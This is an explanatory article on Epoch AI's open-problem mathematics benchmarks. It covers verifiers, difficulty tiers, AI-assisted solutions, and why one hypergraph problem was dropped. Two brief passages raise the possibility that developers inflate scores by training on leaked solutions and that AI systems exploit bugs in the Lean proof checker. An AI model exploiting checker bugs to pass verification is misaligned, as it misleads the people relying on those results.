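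| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would notice and probably learn the outline of the solution | A polynomial with the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know, and it could be one of the year's best results in mathematics | Proofs that certain famous constants are irrational |

When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one. It would rather be surprised by how interesting a solution is than downgrade a problem after someone has solved it.

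These judgements are subjective, and even board members disagree about them. Litt writes in his commentary for Epoch AI that he doesn't care for some of the problems but is willing to defer to specialists. Bloom expects every mathematician to wonder why certain problems are on the list, and thinks the list has succeeded if they also find others that obviously belong there.

### Problems a program can check

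A program can confirm that a particular object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Most of the problems therefore ask for a construction, an algorithm or a counterexample. They come mainly from combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch found the most problems of this kind. Many important questions don't fit the format.

AI systems may be unusually good at finding constructions. Bloom points out that solving the whole collection wouldn't make them superhuman at every part of research. Mathematicians also develop theories and decide which questions to ask, which these problems test only indirectly.

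The format also allows problems that have no solution. Epoch excludes searches that mathematicians expect to fail, such as looking for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. It may include a problem if there is no consensus. For the pilot, it looked for problems whose contributors thought a solution at least 80% likely. By July, it estimated that very likely at least 10% of the 50 problems (5), and probably less than 40% (20), were unsolvable as stated.

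One of the problems involved electing a committee. Voters list the candidates they approve of, and a group of voters deserves seats in proportion to its size. With 100 voters and four seats, 25 voters deserve one seat and 50 deserve two. A group can object to a committee if it can name a set of candidates, no larger than the number of seats it deserves, in which every member of the group approves of more people than in the committee. The task was to find an election in which every possible committee faces such an objection.

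One problem in the collection asked for an election in which every committee faces an objection. Becker, Greger and Peters proved that no such election exists, and they credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the main idea and the proof. According to Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Peters doubts that the team would have found the proof without the model, but also thinks the model couldn't have solved the problem from a simple prompt. Epoch marked the problem as solved, although no answer could have passed the verifier because there was no such election to find.

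This makes failures hard to interpret, because what a model fails to find may not exist. Litt thinks nobody will ever know when AI systems have solved every solvable problem in the collection.

### Numerical evidence instead of proof

For the problem on irrational constants, passing the verifier is strong evidence but not a proof. In 1979 Roger Apéry proved that ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + ... is irrational, meaning it isn't a ratio of whole numbers. He used a rule that computes each term of a sequence from earlier terms. Applying the rule to two different sets of starting values gives two sequences, a_n and b_n, and the fractions b_n/a_n approach ζ(3) very quickly.

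Fast enough convergence proves that the constant is irrational. If the constant were a fraction p/q, multiplying the difference between b_n and a_n × p/q by suitable whole numbers would always give a non-zero whole number. But with fast enough convergence, these products would also shrink towards zero, which is impossible for non-zero whole numbers.

In Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences*, the task is to find similar rules for other constants, including ζ(5). The verifier tests the necessary conditions for the first 650 terms, using the constant's value to 6,000 digits. A false answer could in principle pass these tests and fail at a later term.

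Epoch had to deal with this gap on a problem about the 2-adic numbers, a number system that measures size by divisibility by 2. The goal is to find generators and relations that fully describe the system's absolute Galois group, which encodes the symmetries of all the equations over it. Mathematicians had such descriptions for the corresponding systems based on odd primes, but not for 2.

On 9 June 2026 David Roe, who contributed the problem *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q₂*, got an answer from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that the verifier accepted. Turturean got an accepted answer from GPT-5.5 Pro on 24 June. In July Epoch AI considered both answers likely to be correct but still wanted to know whether an AI system could prove one. Roe and Turturean later wrote up the solution, and Epoch AI now lists the problem as solved by AI, with Claude Fable 5 first.

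### Why Epoch did not require Lean proofs

A proof in Lean would remove this uncertainty, but Epoch AI decided against requiring one for three reasons. Some problems and their possible solutions involve mathematics that is hard to express in Lean today. A model might also solve a problem but fail to translate its solution into Lean, so the benchmark would measure both abilities. Finally, Lean is still maturing, and AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in it.

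The amount of Lean code needed to translate a proof varies enormously. GPT-5.4 Pro's hypergraph argument took about 6,300 lines. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines, although the written proof was 18 pages long. Most of those lines were needed to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite but that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

Epoch has to write a verifier for each problem, and two of the three problems it removed in July had verifiers that might have missed correct solutions. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch, and Bloom, who is on the collection's editorial board, call the verifiers error-prone and argue that most open problems can't be posed in a form that a verifier can check.

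### Funding and access to the verifiers

Epoch funds the collection's expansion with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and by selling access to the verifiers. The main cost is paying mathematicians to formulate the problems and write the verifiers. Anyone can buy access, and Epoch has promised not to give any buyer exclusive rights.

OpenAI, the only buyer as of July, also has access to many of the solutions for Tiers 1–4. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on those solutions, without making it better at mathematics, but Open Problems had no solutions for Epoch to hand over. A verifier lets OpenAI test large numbers of attempts automatically, which may help it solve problems before its competitors do, though an answer that works is still new mathematics. The advantage is small for book graphs or Hadamard matrices, since anyone can write a checker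 in a few lines of code.

If the verifier accepts an answer, buyers must notify Epoch AI and the problem's contributor, and all three then share publication rights. Epoch mentions no duty to report failed attempts, so the arrangement does nothing to reduce reporting bias.

### Problems solved since March

By 31 July Epoch AI counted three problems that AI had solved. Later results include some in the two highest tiers.

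| Problem | People and models involved | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | Claude Fable 5, prompted by Roe; proof written up by Roe and Turturean | AI |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Alpöge, two colleagues and Claude | AI (provisional, August) |
| Polynomial for the Mathieu group M23 | Huang and five co-authors, with help from AI | Humans (August) |
| Fair committees | Becker, Greger and Peters, with GPT-6 Astra | Human + AI |
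| Irrationality of ζ(5) and other constants | A team working with AI | Human + AI |

The symmetries of a polynomial's roots form a group, and the M23 problem is part of a much older project to determine which finite groups can arise this way from polynomials with rational coefficients. The candidates include the 26 sporadic simple groups, which don't fit into any of the infinite families of finite simple groups. Researchers settled the question for 25 of them between 1984 and 1989, leaving only M23.

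*The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, completed the list with an explicit polynomial of degree 23. In the survey on Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* page, the problem's author had estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried to find such a polynomial and that an expert would need 3 to 12 months. In September Epoch gave several problems the new "human + AI" label without listing them in its changelog, so M23 may have been one of them.

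The proof that ζ(5) is irrational settled the most natural target of a problem in the Breakthrough tier. The proof doesn't use a rule like Apéry's, so it could not have passed the verifier, but a Lean version exists. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model, including a proof that another of the problem's targets, Catalan's constant (1 − 1/3² + 1/5² − 1/7² + ...), is irrational.

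The results on committees and on ζ(5) are general proofs, although Epoch had chosen both problems for answers that a program could check. In July, Romik predicted that for at least the next year, AI breakthroughs would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects, with fairly short proofs. Within months, people working with AI had proved these two important statements, which are not counterexamples or rare objects.

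Epoch also hopes that the collection will show whether AI can invent new methods. Bloom wrote in July that AI systems had so far made progress by combining existing techniques, often in unexpected ways. Epoch's labels describe who had the ideas but not how new they were, so mathematicians have to study each solution to determine whether its methods are new.

### FrontierMath Erdős

On 1 September 2026 Epoch introduced a second benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath Erdős, which does give models a score. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website for their difficulty and importance. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

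According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution at Astra's success rate.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this cost $405, so the result didn't count. The conjecture dates from 1931 and concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of size n must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

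With larger budgets and repeated attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. For two of the five, only one of three attempts succeeded. Epoch's 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

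## How important the result was judged to be

Four questions about GPT-5.4 Pro's solution need separate answers: whether Brian's problem was open, whether it was hard, whether it was interesting, and whether the method was new. A problem can stay open because hardly anyone has tried it, and a hard problem may matter to very few people. People who praised or dismissed the solution often gave a single verdict on all four questions.

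The importance of the problems in Epoch AI's collection did not always match their difficulty. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an article on mathematical discovery with AI, gives a tally for autumn 2026 that includes solutions by AI alone and by people working with AI.

| Notability tier | Solved | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 | 27% |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 | 11% |
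| Major advance | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 | 33% |

The upper tiers are too small for a precise comparison, but the share doesn't fall steadily as the problems become more important. Brian's problem isn't in the tally, because Epoch had removed it by then.

### Open, but not widely tried

No one has found a solution that predates March 2026, so the problem appears to have been open until then. Dan Romik, in his commentary for Epoch AI, calls the open status of the collection's problems a strong and honest signal of their difficulty. The strength of that signal depends on how many people have tried to solve them. According to Epoch AI, estimates from contributors to the pilot ranged from 2–4 mathematicians to 50–100, and Brian's estimate of 5–10 was near the bottom.

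Epoch also asked how long the mathematician best able to solve the problem would have to work, full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Brian guessed one to three months. The contributors generally warned that their answers might be no better than noise.

The proof turned out to be short, which can make the problem seem easy. Thomas Bloom allows that some of the collection's problems may look easier in hindsight, since mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until someone found a simple proof. Here, once a solver decides to join four blocks and use the whole budget, three small equations determine the rest. But Brian had considered a similar approach and found it hard to work out. In Epoch's tests, the newest models at the time solved the problem in fewer than half of their attempts and slightly older ones never did, which also suggests that it was moderately difficult,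 at least for AI.

### Questions that papers leave behind

Many open problems in combinatorics have had little attention. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that papers in the field often introduce a new quantity that raises more questions than the authors have time to consider. Some of those questions are probably not very hard, which used to make them good first problems for research students. Gowers thinks that solving a question now counts as a contribution only if it is too hard for a language model.

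He tested this on questions by Mel Nathanson about sums. One concerns how many different results can come from adding two numbers in a set of k whole numbers, where a number may be added to itself. Nathanson had shown that every possible count occurs for some set of numbers between 0 and 2^k − 1, and asked whether a smaller range would be enough. In 17 minutes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found a construction whose range grows only like k², which is the best possible rate.

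Nathanson's argument had in effect used powers of 2, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, because all their pairwise sums are different. The set {1, 2, 5, 7} has the same property, but its largest element is 7 instead of 8, and for large sets this difference can be enormous. The model used one of these denser sets. Gowers suspects that this idea is obvious only after someone has restated Nathanson's step-by-step argument in these terms.

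Gowers's description, which wasn't about H(n), fits Brian's problem only in part. Brian and Larson introduced H(n) while working on something else and left its growth rate open. But they came back to it several times, and two students also worked on it, so it had received more than the week or two of thought that Gowers says authors often can't spare.

Gowers's remarks also affect how much weight to give to publication. On a harder version of Nathanson's question, the model extended work by a student, Isaac Rajagopal, and Gowers judged the result equal to a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD. He writes that a human could have published it, but he saw no point in sending the AI's version to a journal. Brian's prediction that a standard specialty journal would publish a solution to his problem was a fair measure of its worth to specialists when he made it, but became less useful as models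 made publishable results easier to produce.

### What Brian thought of it

Before anyone had solved the problem, Brian rated it "moderately interesting", the lowest rating on Epoch's scale. According to an archived page from Epoch AI, he also thought a solution was fairly likely to lead to more mathematics, because he considered the problem rich enough that most solutions would open new lines of research.

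Afterwards he sounded more enthusiastic, calling the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting" in comments published by Epoch AI. The rating was about how much a solution would matter to mathematicians in general, so it is consistent with his own interest in the problem.

He specifically praised the mathematics, above all the matching bounds. He also wanted to understand why the construction works so well, which is a good sign for his prediction about new avenues. As of early December 2026, however, no follow-up paper had appeared, so the prediction was untested.

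In 2019, Brian and Larson were more cautious about the hypergraph problem, writing that it "may have some independent interest". They had introduced H(n) as a tool for their questions about ideals and series, and GPT-5.4 Pro's larger hypergraphs don't improve the bounds for those questions. The importance of the result therefore depends almost entirely on whether H(n) is worth studying for its own sake.

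### Old ideas in a new combination

The ideas in the proof were familiar, since joining small hypergraphs and using weights both appear in Brian and Larson's paper. GPT-5.4 Pro added a rule for safely joining any number of blocks and a new use for the weights.

Daniel Litt, another member of the editorial board, says that people can properly judge problems that ask for a new record only after someone has solved them, by checking whether the solution contains something new or just applies more computing power to old ideas. The hypergraph solution does well on this test because the model's first reply contains a construction and a proof rather than the output of a large search. The general version also settles the leading coefficient, so nobody can improve on that coefficient.

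Bloom would also ask whether the methods solve other problems or are single-use tricks. The substitution lemma is flexible, since its blocks can be any hypergraphs within their budgets, but nobody appears to have published a use for it outside the study of H(n).

In July 2026, Epoch AI still described even the most impressive AI results in mathematics as applications of known techniques. The hypergraph proof also applies known techniques, though the pilot's rules did not require a caveat for a new adaptation of known results.

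### Why Epoch removed the problem

On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI launched its expanded collection and dropped Brian's problem from it. Epoch wrote in its changelog that, in hindsight, the problem did not meet the minimum bar for notability, and added on the problem's page that this was true "regardless of the content of the AI solution". Epoch did not withdraw its view that the solution was correct, and the page still carries the solution and Brian's comments. Epoch did not explain which requirement the problem failed.

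During the pilot, contributors rated their own problems. Epoch expected a solution to be publishable in its own right, and on 5 March it removed a different problem for not meeting this standard. Brian's problem met it if his prediction about a specialty journal was right. Epoch hadn't published any requirement about a problem's age or how many groups had worked on it.

Epoch AI published a stricter standard in July. Even in the lowest tier, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

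Brian's problem fails the age requirement. He and Larson posed it in August 2019, so it was not quite seven years old when Epoch removed it and wouldn't have qualified until 2029. Brian's earlier question about series is also too recent, since his paper on it dates from 2018. By comparison, the problem on book graphs, which has the same rating, goes back to a theorem from 1978.

It is less clear whether two independent teams had worked on the problem. Brian's estimate of five to ten is of people, not teams, and several of the people he names had close ties to him, including Larson, his co-author, and Page, whose thesis he supervised. The acknowledgements in the 2019 paper include Louis DeBiasio, for his thoughts on H(n), but commenting on a draft isn't a separate attempt. Brian also mentions Jörg Brendle and Tristan van der Vlugt but doesn't describe an attempt on H(n) by either.

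An age requirement makes more sense now that AI can answer questions soon after people ask them. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of mathematics papers in which AI played a substantial part, lists 717 records of named open problems, 36 of which concern problems that mathematicians posed in 2026. A problem that new may be open, but that isn't evidence that anyone tried and failed to solve it. Age is a crude filter, though, and Epoch's descriptions of the higher tiers don't include an age requirement.

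### Moved goalposts or a generous first rating

The removal can look like a change of criteria after the fact. In January, Epoch described the collection as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". So that it couldn't invent reasons later to discount an AI solution, it listed five kinds of caveat that might apply: human collaboration, earlier results, heavy use of conventional computing, faulty verifiers, and a bias towards problems that programs can check. The list didn't include a later decision that the problem had been too minor. Epoch's guidance says that it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it.

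The pattern of removals adds to this suspicion. Epoch's changelog records five removals, two because of unreliable verifiers and one because a counterexample might be too large to check. The other two, the problem from 5 March and Brian's problem, were removed for lack of importance after AI systems had produced solutions to both.

This doesn't show that Epoch was discounting AI's successes. People look more closely at a problem once it has been solved, and they may notice weaknesses they had overlooked before. Epoch had also recruited an editorial board for the expansion, and keeping a problem that failed the new minimum would have been unfair to mathematicians whose proposals the board turned down.

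The first rating may also have been too generous, though that would not be Brian's fault, since he chose the lowest option Epoch offered. If the problem deserved a lower rating, Epoch should have rejected it in January.

Both readings can be right. The ten-year and two-team requirements concern a problem's history, which no solution can change. This supports Epoch's statement that the content of the solution made no difference, but it doesn't show that Epoch would have reconsidered the problem if nobody had solved it. The removal only moves the problem from the bottom of the scale to just below it. Brian's rating from January is the better guide to what GPT-5.4 Pro achieved in March, because he gave it without knowing the outcome.

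The effect on Epoch's statistics is small. If the problem had stayed, the autumn tally for the lowest tier would have been 7 of 23 (30%) instead of 6 of 22 (27%).

### Reactions online

Epoch made a restrained announcement that AI had solved one moderately interesting problem, and asked which would be next. In a long discussion on a forum popular with programmers, readers were more divided. One self-described AI doubter was ready to become a believer if people confirmed the proof. Another reader complained that the human role in such stories is always unclear and that most readers can't tell whether the problems matter.

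The published conversation rebuts the complaint about human help and the Clever Hans objection that a reader of the announcement raised. The complaint about significance is stronger. Several people in the discussion noted that only about ten mathematicians knew the problem well, and one compared the problem to software that doesn't exist only because nobody got round to writing it.

One commenter wrongly dismissed the solution as exhaustive search, which is impossible at the sizes Epoch asked about. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have used about 250,000 tokens to solve the problem, and joked that a tricky programming job from the same day must have been half as hard as an open math problem. Someone replied that a model can use any number of tokens on sudoku without doing anything difficult.

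In much of the thread, people argued over whether language models can have new ideas or only recombine old ones, rather than discussing the hypergraph problem. A researcher answered that most papers' results come from combining existing ideas. The hypergraph proof also combines existing ideas, so it couldn't have settled the argument.

### Mistakes in the coverage

The website Human Progress reprinted two short paragraphs of Epoch's announcement and added nothing. remio's *GPT-5.4 solves its first open math problem from FrontierMath benchmark* added background, but from the wrong collection.

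Readers can also easily confuse Brian's problem with one by the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, which GPT-5.4 solved in the same month. The Garry's List article *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* is about Naskręcki's problem, from FrontierMath Tier 4. Naskręcki had drawn on about 20 years of expertise to write it and had proved the underlying result himself about eight years earlier, although the headline suggests that the problem had been unsolved for 20 years.

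| | Naskręcki's problem | Brian's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
| Did anyone know the answer? | Yes, Naskręcki | No |
| Text of the problem | Secret | Public |
| Origin | An unpublished result, made harder for the benchmark | A question in a 2019 paper |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) in Epoch's tests | Solved in 1 of 11 runs | Solved in 2 of 4 runs |

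The numbers of runs are small and the test conditions may have differed, but the last row suggests that an open problem isn't necessarily harder for a model than one with a known answer. The same article described the open problems as a frontier that was "still intact", but Barreto and Price soon used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of them.

The problem was the first in Epoch's collection to be solved by AI. One blogger called it the first open mathematical problem that any AI had solved, but Epoch's launch article in January had already mentioned several Erdős problems solved by AI.

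The result gives no new bound on the classical Ramsey numbers, though the title "A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs" could suggest that it does. Epoch's collection includes a separate question about the Ramsey numbers of book graphs, which remains unsolved.

Brian appears to be the only mathematician who has published an assessment of this solution. Bloom, Litt and Romik wrote about the collection as a whole. A month after the hypergraph solution, GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196. The Decoder reported that Terence Tao, commenting in a forum discussion of the proof, thought the connection it revealed could matter well beyond that problem. Nobody of comparable standing has said anything similar about the hypergraph construction.

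### Its place in 2026

AI soon produced results that many more mathematicians cared about. In May, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explained how an OpenAI model had refuted a famous conjecture of Erdős about points in the plane. Gowers, one of the nine authors, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and that no earlier AI-generated proof "has come close to that". In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about graphs that had been open for more than 50 years. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reported that Noga Alon called the conjecture well known and the proof surprisingly short. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*,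 counted 63% of them as full solutions. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Compared with these results, the hypergraph result deserves attention mainly as an early, unusually well-documented case. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, whereas anyone can read the whole conversation for Brian's problem, the rating he gave beforehand and the scores of the models that failed.
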